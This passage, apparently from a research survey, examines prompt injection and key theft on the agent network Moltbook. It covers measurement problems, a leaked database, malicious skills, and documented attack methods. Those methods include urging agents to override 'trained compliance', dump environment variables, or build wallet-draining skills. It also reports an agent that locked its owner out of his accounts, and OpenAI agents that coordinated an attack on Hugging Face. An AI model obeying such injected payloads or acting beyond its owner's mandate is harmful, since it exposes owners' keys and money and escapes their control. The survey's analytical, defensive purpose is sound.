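| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 394,221 posts, 2,100,589 comments | 27 January–9 March | Similarity to labelled posts | 179,136 malicious items (7.2%) |

### Why the figures disagree

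Three of these works report figures slightly above 18%, but they don't measure the same thing. Manik and Wang's figure is the share of posts with an action word. The 10a Labs figure, 18.28%, is the share of posts that are toxic, manipulative or malicious, most of which have nothing to do with injection. Keane's 18.85% appears to be a mistake.

Keyword searches also count posts that discuss attacks as attacks. For example, a post warning agents about the phrase "ignore previous instructions" would match a search for that phrase. Such posts are probably common, because agents on Moltbook often write about security. When 10a Labs grouped the most-commented posts by subject, the third-largest group was about malicious skills and whether to trust other people's code. Posts like these may be why the "manipulation" matches in *Agents in the Wild* came from 1,605 different agents, which would be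 a surprisingly large number of attackers.

The same paper has other signs of overcounting. Its keywords marked 74% of the content in a sports community as safety-related, perhaps because "attack" and "defense" are ordinary words in sport. A search for cryptocurrency terms matched 55.5% of posts, largely because one of the terms, MOLT, also begins the site's name. Zhang, Mei and colleagues noticed the problem with MOLT and say that their keyword methods may also overcount or undercount attacks.

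Counting duplicates can raise an injection rate several times over. On the open web, Khodayari and colleagues found that about 15,300 injections came from 363 templates. On Moltbook, 10a Labs traced 1,884 posts with the same kind of injection to two accounts, thehackerman and Hackerclaw, probably run by one person. The posts asked for upvotes and follows and appeared in bursts over a few hours on 31 January, including 1,018 in one minute. Riegler and Gautam had found only 60 of thehackerman's posts. If their sample had included all 1,884 posts, their rate would have been 10.8% instead of 2.6%, with no additional attackers.

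It isn't clear how 10a Labs labelled these posts in its own count. Its largest cluster of malicious posts contained only about 207, so 10a Labs must have put most of the 1,884 under another label or removed them as duplicates before clustering.

Jiang and colleagues found that the share of toxic, manipulative and malicious posts reached 66.71% in the busiest hour of 31 January, and that the share was generally higher in busy hours. They connect the peak with conversations about agents' identity and morals. But Hackerclaw posted an anti-human slogan 4,999 times in one minute that afternoon. If that was during the busiest hour, one person with a script could have produced both the traffic and the harmful content.

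The samples differ too. *Interaction Theater* (2026) combined three public collections of Moltbook data. Of the 213,924 posts in Simula's archive, 125,618 were missing from the other two collections, even though the larger of those had more than three times as many posts as Simula's. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), the site reported 2.36 million posts and 14.3 million comments by 29 March. The earlier Simula count covers less than 1% of those posts, and it included only 2,812 of the 232,813 comments that Moltbook reported at the time of the count.

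The share of Moltbook posts of any kind depends on whether spam is counted in the total. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens made up 64.1% of the posts in Moltbook's largest community, or about 41% of all posts on the site. Excluding these messages would make the share of any other kind of post about 1.7 times as large.

An agent's chance of meeting an injection depends on how many posts it reads and which ones, not only on these rates. If 2.6% of posts contain an injection and an agent reads 25 posts chosen at random, the chance that it reads at least one injection is 1 − 0.974²⁵, or about 48%. But posts in a feed aren't a random selection. An agent that sorts posts by age might see only injections during a flood and none an hour later. An agent that sorts by popularity might never see the flood, since most duplicates get few votes.

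### How false positives can swamp a rare attack

Even a fairly accurate detector gives a misleading count when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 posts contain requests for agents' keys. If a detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900 posts, which is 1,998, it flags 2,088 posts in total. A researcher who trusts that count will report a rate of 2.1% when the true rate is 0.1%, and only about 4% of the flagged posts will contain such a request.

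In general, let p be the true share of injections, s the share of injections that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. Then:

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

When p is very small, the measured rate is mostly f. With the same detector, a forum with no injections would appear to have a rate of 2%. For even half of the flagged posts in the example above to be real injections, f would have to be about 0.09%, or less than one mistake in a thousand harmless posts. Duplicates make this worse, because a detector that wrongly flags one harmless text will also flag every copy of it.

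None of the Moltbook counts comes with a figure for f. Keane adjusted the keywords after reading 500 items, and 10a Labs had people check about 400 posts across its four labels, but neither published an error rate. Reading a few hundred random posts wouldn't help much, because if 0.1% of posts were injections, a sample of 500 would contain 0.5 injections on average. Reading a random sample of the flagged posts and counting the real injections would be more informative.

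*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that 86.1% of its detector's flags were correct in an initial check. The detector then flagged 2,030 of 196,682 résumés, or about 1%. If it was equally accurate on these, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés contained real injections, and the total would also include any it missed. Injections were easier to identify there than on Moltbook because the study looked for hidden text, and an honest applicant has little reason to hide instructions in a résumé. On Moltbook, instructions are normal and in plain view.

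There is no usable count of requests for keys specifically. Simula's figure of 580 is the closest, but without a description of the detector, nobody can tell whether most of those are attacks or false alarms.

### Matches for API keys

Researchers usually use patterns to search for exposed keys also. Many services give their keys a recognisable form, such as a fixed prefix followed by a long run of letters and digits, and a program can search millions of posts for strings of that form.

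Zhang, Mei and colleagues found 572 matches for API keys, from 101 agents. At least one had the form of an Anthropic key. The key matches were a small part of the 25,376 items that the leak scan flagged, which also included internal web addresses, file paths and mentions of agents' instruction files. A single agent produced 8,118 of the flagged items, but its matches were for environment variables, IP addresses and internal web addresses, not keys. The researchers suggest that some operators use automated tools to extract secrets from other agents. The large number of matches from one agent is weak evidence for that, because an agent that regularly posts reports about its own server could produce just as many.

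Two larger searches found far fewer keys. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) searched 232,497 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days. They found 48 matches for API keys, 140 for passwords and seven for seed phrases, the lists of words that can restore a cryptocurrency wallet. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. They found 47 matches for several kinds of keys and login tokens, 38 of them distinct, and 67 for passwords.

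Zhang, Mei and colleagues found about 12 times as many matches as either of the other groups, even though their collection was much smaller. Their paper doesn't give the exact patterns, but a looser pattern is the most likely explanation. A loose pattern might accept any text after the words "API key", while a strict one accepts only the key format of a particular service.

Brach and colleagues searched for "sk-" followed by 20 to 100 letters, digits, hyphens or underscores, which is the format of OpenAI's keys. As printed in their appendix, the pattern doesn't require "sk" to be at the start of a word, so it would also match part of "task-scheduling-for-beginners", which could easily occur in a web address or file name. It would miss any key that starts differently, such as a GitHub token. Their password pattern matches whatever follows the word "password" and a separator, so it could match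 a warning never to share a password.

### What a matched key can be

A string in the right format may be a live key, which a thief could use at once. It may also be a real key that has expired or that its owner has cancelled.

Many other matches were probably never real keys. Documentation often includes a placeholder to show where the key goes, and agents copy documentation into their posts. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) shows that Moltbook's own heartbeat file had a command with such a placeholder. A post that quoted the file could match a loose search pattern. Programmers also use dummy keys for testing, and an attacker may publish one as bait.

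A model can also invent a key. The web page for the *moltbook data repository*, an early public copy of the site's content, includes a warning that language models made up a large share, possibly a majority, of the stories on Moltbook. A story about an agent leaking its owner's key might well include a made-up key.

The surest way to find out whether an exposed key works is to try it. Zerhoudi and colleagues sent requests to the services concerned. The 14 distinct keys they could test were private encryption keys and keys for Amazon's and Google's clouds, GitHub and the payment company Stripe. They confirmed none as live. They couldn't determine whether the other 24 worked, because nothing in the text showed which service would accept them.

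Someone may still have posted a working key. Some of the keys were several days old when the researchers tested them, so their owners had time to cancel them. The sample of 14 is also small. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for connecting agents to tools. Only 2,117 of these, about 9%, were valid, even though people put real keys in such files. If each of the 14 Moltbook keys had a 9% chance of being live, the researchers would have had about a 27% chance of finding none.

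The searches probably also missed the most important leaks. An owner who notices a key in a public comment will delete the comment, and Brach and colleagues point out that their collection doesn't contain deleted or private material. It would also lack keys that agents sent in private messages or directly to an attacker's server. Even a live key in a post could have been posted by accident, without any injection.

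## Reported attempts by agents to take keys and money from other agents

Automated counts measure how many posts resemble attacks, but not what each attacker wanted or whether the attack worked. Researchers and reporters have also described individual attempts on Moltbook, mostly from its first few weeks. They could read the attacker's request and the public replies, but not the private files and transcripts of the agents that saw the request, so they rarely know whether the attempt succeeded.

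### Requests for follows, votes and keys

An account named "AdolfHitler" wrote the comment that left a blank for the reader's Moltbook key. Riegler and Gautam found four posts and 24 comments by this account in their sample from late January 2026. It wrote most of the comments with ready-made commands (17 of 28) and accounted for most of the matches in a search for manipulative language (18 of 21).

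The account pressured agents by telling them that any hesitation they felt was "trained compliance" and not their own judgment. The comment with the command urged them to act on their reaction before the system talked them out of it. This tactic targets a model's safety training, because a model that accepts the argument has a reason to ignore its doubts.

Running the command would have gained the account a follower without exposing the agent's key. An agent could still have exposed its key by posting the command in a reply with the key filled in, but Riegler and Gautam report no such reply. They also don't report how many followers the account had, which might have shown roughly how many agents ran the command.

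Another post from the same week, by an account called PersistentOne, posed as a study of memory loss. The AI Times' *Social Engineering Attack Targets Agents on Moltbook* (2026), an article on a website that refers to agents as "we", reports that to take part, agents had to upvote the post, comment, follow the account and type a word to confirm. PersistentOne presented these steps as task requirements and admitted in the post to using this wording to make agents comply. The post did not ask for credentials, and the article doesn't report how many agents took part.

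The most direct requests for API keys asked agents to print their environment variables and share the output. The AI Times' *Active Attack Patterns Targeting Agents Right Now* (2026) republished a warning about these requests by OlusoOtito, whom the site calls a security researcher. The requests often included made-up credentials as an example, so that sharing real ones would look normal. This could work well on language models, which tend to continue patterns in their context.

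A single command of this kind can reveal keys for model providers and cloud services, GitHub tokens and network settings, including keys that the agent has never used. But OlusoOtito names no victim or attacking account. OlusoOtito advises anyone who shared the output to replace their keys at once, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't show that anyone shared it.

OlusoOtito also saw posts offering bitcoin to agents that replied with a wallet address. An address only lets other people send money to the wallet, so an attacker can't use it to empty the wallet. It can still help the attacker trace the owner's transactions and pick out wealthy targets.

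### From a bait post to a wallet

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes a more elaborate attempt, this one to take money. It began with a post in which an agent claimed that its owner abused it and that it was sharing the private key to the owner's Ethereum wallet in revenge. Zenity Labs thinks the attacker may have chosen this subject to attract agents with cryptocurrency skills.

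The injection was in other posts by the same account. It opened with a tag that marked the following text as critical instructions. Next came a long payload with instructions to create a skill for transferring cryptocurrency without confirmation. An agent that obeyed would have built a tool for stealing from its owner, and the skill could have stayed on the machine after the post was gone from the agent's context.

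For the attack to succeed, an agent that met the bait in its feed had to come across the account's other posts, then treat the payload as a task, build a working skill and have access to a wallet with money in it. Zenity Labs suspects that agents with wallet tools were at risk, but writes that the success of the attempts "has not yet been verified". If the payload named a receiving address, the public record of Ethereum transactions would show whether money arrived there, though not why. Zenity Labs does not report checking that record.

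Zenity Labs also describes a post that attracted agents by announcing that it was already popular. Other agents upvoted it, which Zenity Labs interprets as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The votes are weak evidence for this, because votes on Moltbook were easy to fake. In *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes a post by an account called Shellraiser that received 316,416 upvotes, which he estimated was more than the number of agents on the site. He concluded that the account's owner had found a way to create unlimited votes, and linked the campaign to a cryptocurrency of the same name.

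### Attacks on Permiso's agent

The security company Permiso, now part of Okta, observed attacks by running its own OpenClaw agent, Rufio. According to Permiso's *Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem*, the company gave Rufio the mission to "hunt things that hurt agents and their humans". Rufio found malicious skills and posted warnings about them on Moltbook, and other accounts replied almost immediately with prompt injections.

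One reply, from an account called samaltman, contained instructions for Rufio to delete its own account. The attack evidently failed, since Rufio was still posting when Permiso published its findings. The same account also tried to get agents to change the files that define their personalities, which would have affected everything they did afterward, on Moltbook and elsewhere.

Permiso considered two other accounts, chandog and hyperstitions, the most dangerous. Both combined prompt injection with attempts to get money, and they used the same Ethereum wallet. Permiso inferred that they were working together, which is the most likely explanation. But one of them could have been a victim, because an agent that obeyed an instruction to repeat a payload would also repeat the attacker's wallet address.

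Other accounts on Permiso's list promoted cryptocurrencies, made up statistics to appear trustworthy, or spread text meant to bypass models' restrictions. One tried to make agents fetch a skill from an outside server. Permiso does not describe any of these accounts asking for an API key, although a skill from an outside server could steal one. The credential theft it documents in detail came through skills. It does not report that any agent obeyed an injection on Moltbook.

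### The exchange with the fake keys

In a story from Moltbook's early days, one agent tries to get another's API keys, and the other replies with fake keys and a command to delete everything on the first agent's computer. The Biggish retells the story briefly, crediting unnamed "security researchers", and doesn't identify the two accounts. An interview in Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts* also describes a bot that pressed others to hand over an API key. This may be the same incident.

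These accounts are not enough to establish whether the exchange was genuine or whether a person wrote one or both sides of it. *Welcome to Moltbook* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the episodes that went viral during the first days and does not mention the exchange. That is only weak evidence against the story, because Mowshowitz didn't try to cover everything.

The wording doesn't help settle this, because telling someone to run that command is an old prank that programmers play on beginners. A model trained on internet forums would know it, and so would anyone who wanted to make up a funny screenshot. Most current Linux systems also refuse to run the command in its usual form. Even if the exchange happened as told, it was an attempted theft in which no real key changed hands.

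### Agents that warned others

Some agents recognised attacks and said so in comments. Under the posts with the wallet payload, Zenity Labs found one comment that analysed the attack in detail, another that warned agents not to process the text, and a third that pointed out the payload could spread like a worm. Agents also commented that the post about its own popularity was a trap for collecting votes, and explained why it worked.

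Agents have also pooled their warnings outside the comments. Permiso describes how agents report threats to MoltThreats, a service from a group called Prompt Intel. Rufio was among its first contributors. Zenity Labs describes what is probably the same service and notes that people still review the agents' findings.

Zenity Labs suggests this may be the first observed case of agents independently exposing other agents' malicious activity, but it is unclear how independently they acted. Permiso had told Rufio to look for threats, and other owners may have given their agents similar instructions.

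Alexander was less impressed by how agents reacted to spam and injected comments. He found most of them oddly indifferent, though a few vaguely suggested doing something about it. He thought these responses were poor enough to have been written by agents, and suspected human involvement in one that was more to the point. But quality is an unreliable way to tell whether a human was involved, because a capable model that notices an injection can easily write a good analysis of it.

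The warnings in the comments probably protected few of the agents most at risk. An agent may fetch a post without its comments, or act on the post before reading them. A model that can recognise the attack is less likely to fall for it, so the agents most at risk are those that have to trust someone else's warning. Attackers can exploit that trust by disguising a payload as a security warning, and an honest warning that quotes the payload puts it into more agents' context.

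### Who wrote the attacks?

There is strong evidence that people scripted many posts on Moltbook. A researcher at the security company Tenable posted there directly without difficulty, although Zhang, Mei and colleagues write that people can post only through AI assistants. According to Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, the researcher had Claude Code write a small program for posting, commenting and voting, then registered several accounts, and nobody seemed to notice. The bursts of thousands of posts in a minute, described earlier, also look like the work of a script rather than of agents on a timer.

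Several viral posts turned out to be marketing or fakes. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute investigated three of the most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist, according to Fortune (2026). Someone also got an account posing as xAI's chatbot Grok verified by tricking the real Grok into confirming it on X. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whose excited post helped make the site famous, conceded that many posts were "explicitly prompted and fake".

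Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded in a blog post, quoted in another Fortune article (2026), that Moltbook "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". Wiz's low count of human owners shows that some people controlled a great many accounts, but not whether they or their agents chose the words, since each agent in a fleet can write its own posts.

There is also good evidence that agents wrote much of the ordinary conversation. Alexander asked his own copy of Claude to take part, and its comments resembled those already on the site. Mowshowitz quotes another owner whose agent posted about a conversation with him that never took place, which the owner is unlikely to have scripted. Mowshowitz concludes that most of the activity was real but that widely shared posts were more likely to be fake. His view is reasonable, and it gives particular reason to doubt that the fake-keys exchange was real.

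None of these examples involves an attack, however. An agent that invents an anecdote on its own would not necessarily try to steal a key on its own.

The account samaltman comes closest to an agent that attacked others without instructions. Alexander saw it leave imitation prompt injections under hundreds of posts, apparently to cause chaos. Mowshowitz quotes a report by Kat Woods about an agent named sam_altman, probably the same one. Its owner had reportedly given it only the goal of saving the environment. It began telling other agents to conserve water by writing less, which fits the hashtag about an "efficiency rebellion" that Permiso saw in samaltman's injections. The owner then said that the agent had locked him out of his accounts and that a friend had to unplug the computer.

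If this account is accurate, an agent with a harmless goal chose on its own to manipulate other agents. Woods asked the owner whether the story was a hoax but had received no answer. Mowshowitz guesses that the owner set it up as a joke that got out of hand. Only the agent's instructions and transcripts could show whether the agent or its owner came up with the injections.

Many attacks may have been partly directed by owners and partly devised by their agents. *When Agents Talk*, by 10a Labs, uses the term "delegated agency" for agents whose owners write their beliefs, personality and posting rules, and which then write and reply to posts continuously. An owner could tell such an agent to promote a coin and leave the method to the model. SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network* reports that, according to Permiso, some agents had instructions to use prompt injection on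 others. Permiso's own report describes the attackers' posts and the shared wallet, but doesn't reproduce any such instructions.

The name on an account doesn't prove who controls it. Tran points out that an operator can combine their own agents with hijacked accounts that already have a good reputation.

10a Labs points out that who wrote a payload makes little difference to its victims. Authorship does matter for predicting attacks. If people wrote them, the number of attacks depends on how many people find the crime worthwhile, but agents that invent attacks while pursuing other goals could cause harm that nobody intended.

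Agents can influence one another outside Moltbook. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for the AI evaluator METR, examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the platform Hugging Face. The incident was a case of peer influence rather than key theft by injection.

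### Has anyone verified a stolen key?

None of these reports contains a verified case of an agent giving up a working key because of another account's post. Tenable's researcher came closest to showing that agents comply with a stranger's requests. The researcher asked agents for simple information about their computers and tried to get them to run a command, with "minimal success", although the attempts did elicit some information. When the researcher separately asked friendly interview questions, agents revealed their owners' first names and hobbies. Tenable reports no keys among the answers, and the researcher saw no sign that attackers were compromising agents in bulk.

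Rotalabs (2026), a company that researches trust in AI systems, describes a post that told agents to verify their identity by putting their API keys in the comments, and says that "multiple agents posted their API keys publicly". It calls this an observed pattern but gives no link, account name or number of agents. The attack is plausible, but it would have left public evidence that Rotalabs could have shown.

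Frank on Fraud's *AI Agents Built Social Network* states that hundreds of hidden messages were meant to trick agents into handing over passwords, API keys and financial credentials. The article appears to rely on Riegler and Gautam's count of injected posts, but the example they printed was only a request for votes and a follow.

| Source | What the attacker wanted | Did an agent comply? | Verified theft of a key? |
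|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | A follow, using the reader's own key | Not reported | No |
| The AI Times | Environment variables, including API keys | Not reported | No |
| Zenity Labs | A cryptocurrency transfer | Not verified | No |
| Permiso | Deleted accounts, money, changed personality files | Rufio did not; others unknown | No |
| The Biggish | API keys | No, the target sent fake keys | No |
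| Tenable | Information about computers, running a command | Some gave information | No |
| Rotalabs | API keys | Yes, according to Rotalabs, without evidence | No |

Although no case has been verified, one test suggests that some of the attempts could have worked on a poorly protected agent. Mowshowitz quotes Lucas Valbuena, who tested OpenClaw with a service called ZeroLeaks and reported that 91% of the injection attacks succeeded. His main concern was that strangers could extract an agent's instructions and memory files, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent on Moltbook would reveal a key.

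Verifying a theft would require the injected post, a transcript in which the agent reads it and sends the key, and a record of someone else using that key. An agent's confession would not be enough, since agents on Moltbook invent experiences. An owner who found clear signs that a Moltbook key had been misused in early February 2026 would still have had trouble identifying the cause, because the thief could have copied the key from the open database without deceiving any agent.

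## Keys lost through the Moltbook database and through malicious skills

Until late on 31 January 2026, three days after Moltbook launched, anyone who found its database could read the login token of every registered agent. This is the largest known exposure of agents' keys, and it involved no prompt injection. In the same week, attackers began publishing OpenClaw skills that stole keys, mostly with ordinary malware.

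### How the database came to be open

Moltbook keeps its data in Supabase, a hosted database service that a website can query from the visitor's browser. The browser needs the database's address and a key, and Moltbook included both in the JavaScript it sent to every visitor. Wiz researchers found both within minutes of browsing the site, according to their *Hacking Moltbook*.

Supabase designed this key to identify a project, much like an account number, so publishing it is not in itself a mistake. Supabase relies on row-level security to protect the data. These database rules determine which rows of a table each visitor may read or change. With them, a stranger who requests agents' login tokens gets an error or an empty list. Moltbook had no effective rules, so the public key gave anyone administrator access. Wiz requested a few agents' names and tokens and received those of the site's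 most popular agents.

Wiz then looked for other tables. When the researchers requested a table that didn't exist, the error message included hints about the names of real ones. They used these hints and a query that lists a database's structure to work out that about 4.75 million records were exposed.

Jameson O'Reilly, a hacker who had already exposed several flaws in OpenClaw, found the open database independently. 404 Media first reported it on 31 January in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. O'Reilly had earlier offered to help Matt Schlicht with a different vulnerability. Schlicht replied that he would give everything to AI and asked O'Reilly to send whatever he had. O'Reilly sent instructions for the AI, heard nothing for a day, and then came across the database. He said that two database commands would have protected the tokens.

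### Forum tokens and keys to outside services

The database held about 1.5 million Moltbook API tokens. Each token let an intruder post, comment and send messages as one agent, but not run commands on its owner's computer or spend the owner's money at OpenAI. 404 Media's headline is slightly misleading, because an intruder would have controlled the agent's account, not the software behind it.

Most of the tokens were probably worth little. Wiz counted about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study of the site's first two weeks, found that only 55,932 agents posted or commented, fewer than 4% of those with exposed tokens. Unused accounts still had some value, because each agent's record also contained the codes for claiming ownership. O'Reilly told Gizmodo (*It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*) that an attacker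 could have used these codes to take over any of 1.47 million accounts that nobody had verified yet.

The more valuable keys were in private messages. Wiz could read 4,060 private conversations between agents, which Moltbook stored without encryption. Some contained credentials for other companies' services, including OpenAI keys that a thief could have used at the owner's expense.

Wiz doesn't report how many such keys it found, whether they worked or why agents had sent them. An attacker may have tricked some agents into sending keys, but an owner could also have told one agent to pass a key to another. The messages show that searches of public posts miss some exposed keys.

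Most agents' outside keys were on their owners' machines and never in Moltbook's database, but those machines weren't always safe either. According to Okta's *Agents run amok*, O'Reilly used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found that many owners had accidentally exposed their OpenClaw agents' control panels. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported that an intruder could use an exposed agent to reach everything its owner had connected to it, including Signal messages.

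The database also exposed about 35,000 email addresses, including 29,631 that belonged to people who had signed up for early access to a product for developers.

### Why write access mattered

Wiz could change posts as well as read private data. It tested this by replacing the title and text of a live post with a notice about its security test. By then Moltbook had blocked access to the tables with tokens and messages, but anyone could still edit any post on the site.

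For an attacker, editing a popular post is better than writing a new one because the popular post already has votes, a place in the feed and an author with followers. In the earlier invented example, an attacker with write access could have put the fake troubleshooting tip into the day's top post, and Ana's agent would have fetched it at its next heartbeat.

A stolen token would have let an attacker write new posts under a trusted name. O'Reilly pointed out that the database contained the token of an agent belonging to Andrej Karpathy, who has 1.9 million followers on X. O'Reilly mainly worried that people might believe a cryptocurrency scam or a political statement came from Karpathy, but other agents would have read the same posts.

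O'Reilly also described a subtler attack, in which an intruder adds instructions to an agent's own past posts. When the agent later rereads those posts, the instructions look like its own words, and it may follow them. This is plausible, but O'Reilly didn't report testing it. It would work only on agents that reread their old posts, and a model might treat those posts as cautiously as any other text from the site.

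The fault also weakens some of the evidence about who carried out attacks on Moltbook, because Simula's count of injected posts covers 28 to 31 January, when the database was open.

### The repair and the reset of tokens

Wiz reported the fault to Schlicht at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook fixed it in stages. It protected the agents' tokens at 23:29 and the private messages at 00:13, and it blocked changes to posts at 00:44. Wiz then found more exposed tables, including the one with the developers' email addresses, and Moltbook secured the last of them at 01:00, just under three hours after the report.

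These repairs did not disable tokens that someone had already copied. Moltbook had to replace every token to do that, and O'Reilly doubted that it would. He told Gizmodo that replacing them would lock out all the agents, and that Moltbook had no way to send them new tokens unless it had recorded how to contact each agent's owner.

Moltbook replaced the keys, according to Li. The site was offline for about 44 hours, and when it restarted on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li's data on posting times fit this account. Agents that post at regular intervals are probably running on a timer, while irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting the agent. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular patterns, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if agents couldn't return until their owners noticed the problem.

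O'Reilly was also right that a reset would be disruptive. About three quarters of the agents that Li classed as autonomous never reappeared in the data, although some of their owners may have lost interest.

The reset didn't affect the OpenAI keys in private messages, which only their owners or OpenAI could cancel. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed, but its write-up doesn't mention anyone warning those owners.

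Nobody has shown that a thief used any of the exposed keys. The only documented uses of the fault are tests in which 404 Media changed O'Reilly's Moltbook account, with his permission, and Wiz edited a post. The lack of other reports is only weak evidence that nobody else got in, because Wiz and O'Reilly found the fault separately within days of the launch, so others could have found it too. A thief with a valid token would also have sent the same kinds of requests as the agent. Moltbook's server logs might show the difference, for instance through an unfamiliar network address, but neither Wiz nor 404 Media reports that anyone reviewed them.

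### Skills that steal keys

Malicious skills could steal API keys from owners' own machines. The AI Times' *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library* (30 January 2026) reported that Rufio, Permiso's agent, had scanned all 286 skills then in OpenClaw's registry and found one credential stealer, disguised as a weather tool. The skill read the settings file where most agents keep their API keys and sent the contents to an outside web address.

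The AI Times is a weak source, but *ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit of the registry by the security company Koi, describes a matching skill called rankaj and prints part of its code. Once the skill is running, its code copies the file directly, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model to do it.

Other skills posed as trading tools. OpenSourceMalware's *Clawdbot Skills Ganked Your Crypto* dates the first wave to 27–29 January and lists skills named after the prediction market Polymarket and the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Each had 500 to 700 lines of convincing documentation, often with the malicious instruction in plain text in the first paragraph. Koi found that three of them contained instructions to install malware disguised as a login tool. Two other Polymarket skills appeared to work as advertised, but a hidden line of code gave the attacker control of the machine whenever someone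 used them to search for a market.

Most of the malicious skills Koi found came from one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills imitated cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools and even ClawHub's own software, and required users to install a fake helper program. On Windows, this program was a trojan that recorded keystrokes and could capture API keys. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer takes saved passwords, server login keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, reported that 16 security engines flagged the Mac program.

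According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing these skills required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old. Attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to make their skills look popular. O'Reilly had shown how easy this was by using a script to add 4,000 downloads to the count of a harmless test skill.

Download counts are therefore poor evidence of how many people an attack reached. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports nearly 100 installations of a fake ClawHub tool, but some of those installations could also have been faked. Even a real installation doesn't prove theft, since the owner may never have run the malware. None of these investigations identifies a victim whose API key a thief later used.

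### When a malicious skill is prompt injection

The weather skill and the Polymarket skills with the hidden line are ordinary malware. Their code does the harm, and the same code would work in a program unrelated to AI.

A skill that requires a fake helper program is harder to classify. The instructions in Koi's example told Mac users to copy a script and paste it into the command line. If a person does this, the attacker has tricked them, as in a phishing email. But OpenClaw can run commands itself, so an agent may read the same instructions and install the malware without asking the user, in which case the text works as prompt injection.

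This ambiguity affects the most detailed breakdown, *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub, 86.3% relied on a fake prerequisite, and only 12 (1.7%) were mainly attempts to change the agent's goals, identity or rules. *MalSkillBench* presents one skill with a fake prerequisite as an example of prompt injection, yet describes injection as nearly absent from the collection. If every instruction that could lead an agent to install malware counted as injection, most of the 703 would qualify.

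The 1.7% figure may also be too low because injection is harder to detect than malicious code. The best detector that Guo and colleagues tested found nearly all the skills with malicious code but performed much worse on those that relied on text.

Some skills are clearly prompt injections. Guo and colleagues found one that rewrote an agent's purpose and told it to collect other agents' system prompts (the standing instructions from their developers or owners) and recruit those agents to the same project. In February 2026, VirusTotal described a similar skill, wake-up, billed as a shared consciousness for AI agents. It told each agent to recruit others and recorded who had recruited whom. Neither description mentions API key theft.

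A skill can also split an attack between text and code. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a presentation tool whose instructions require a backup after each edit. The backup script uploads the file to a stranger's server. The instruction looks harmless on its own, and many legitimate scripts upload files. The example appears to come from a set of test attacks collected by researchers, so it shows how such a skill could work rather than what criminals have done.

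Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill can also misuse the agent's logged-in accounts without stealing a key.

### How many skills were malicious?

| Source | Date of sample (2026) | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | About 1 February | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 (under 8%) |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | Not stated | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) |
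| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April | 66,157 | 627 (0.9%) |

The counts differ partly because the researchers did different amounts of checking. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* counts only skills that its researchers confirmed by hand, and they didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. They also counted copies of the same skill separately. Zhao and colleagues ran the 2,473 skills their scanner flagged in isolation, reviewed the results, and found that about a quarter were malicious.

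Outdated totals can also inflate the percentages. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco estimate that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub. That percentage fits a registry of about 4,000 skills, but Koi found a similar number of malicious skills in a registry of more than 10,700.

A few publishers account for most of the malicious skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the security company Antiy attributed 1,184 of them to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. In Zhao and colleagues' sample, two accounts were responsible for 88% of the confirmed cases. Removing a few accounts can therefore greatly reduce the number of malicious skills, which is a poor indicator of the number of attackers.

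By 15 July 2026, only 23 of the 627 skills that Zhao and colleagues had confirmed were still identifiable in the registry, and ClawHub had labelled all 23 malicious or suspicious. But Trend Micro, another security company, found malicious skills on other skill sites and in ClawHub's public code archive after ClawHub had taken them down. An owner who installed one before its removal would still have to delete it, check the machine for malware and replace every key the agent could reach.

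## A field test in which agents followed planted links

People who found hostile posts on Moltbook could seldom tell how many agents had acted on them. Researchers at the security company Zenity instead published their own posts with a link to a harmless page that recorded its visitors. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in under a week. The posts never asked for a key, so the test covers only the early stages of an attack, in which an agent reads a stranger's post and acts on it.

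### Getting a post in front of agents

The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* names the researchers as Stav Cohen and Joao Donato. They wanted to know how many agents were really active and where, and to show that an outsider could steer them.

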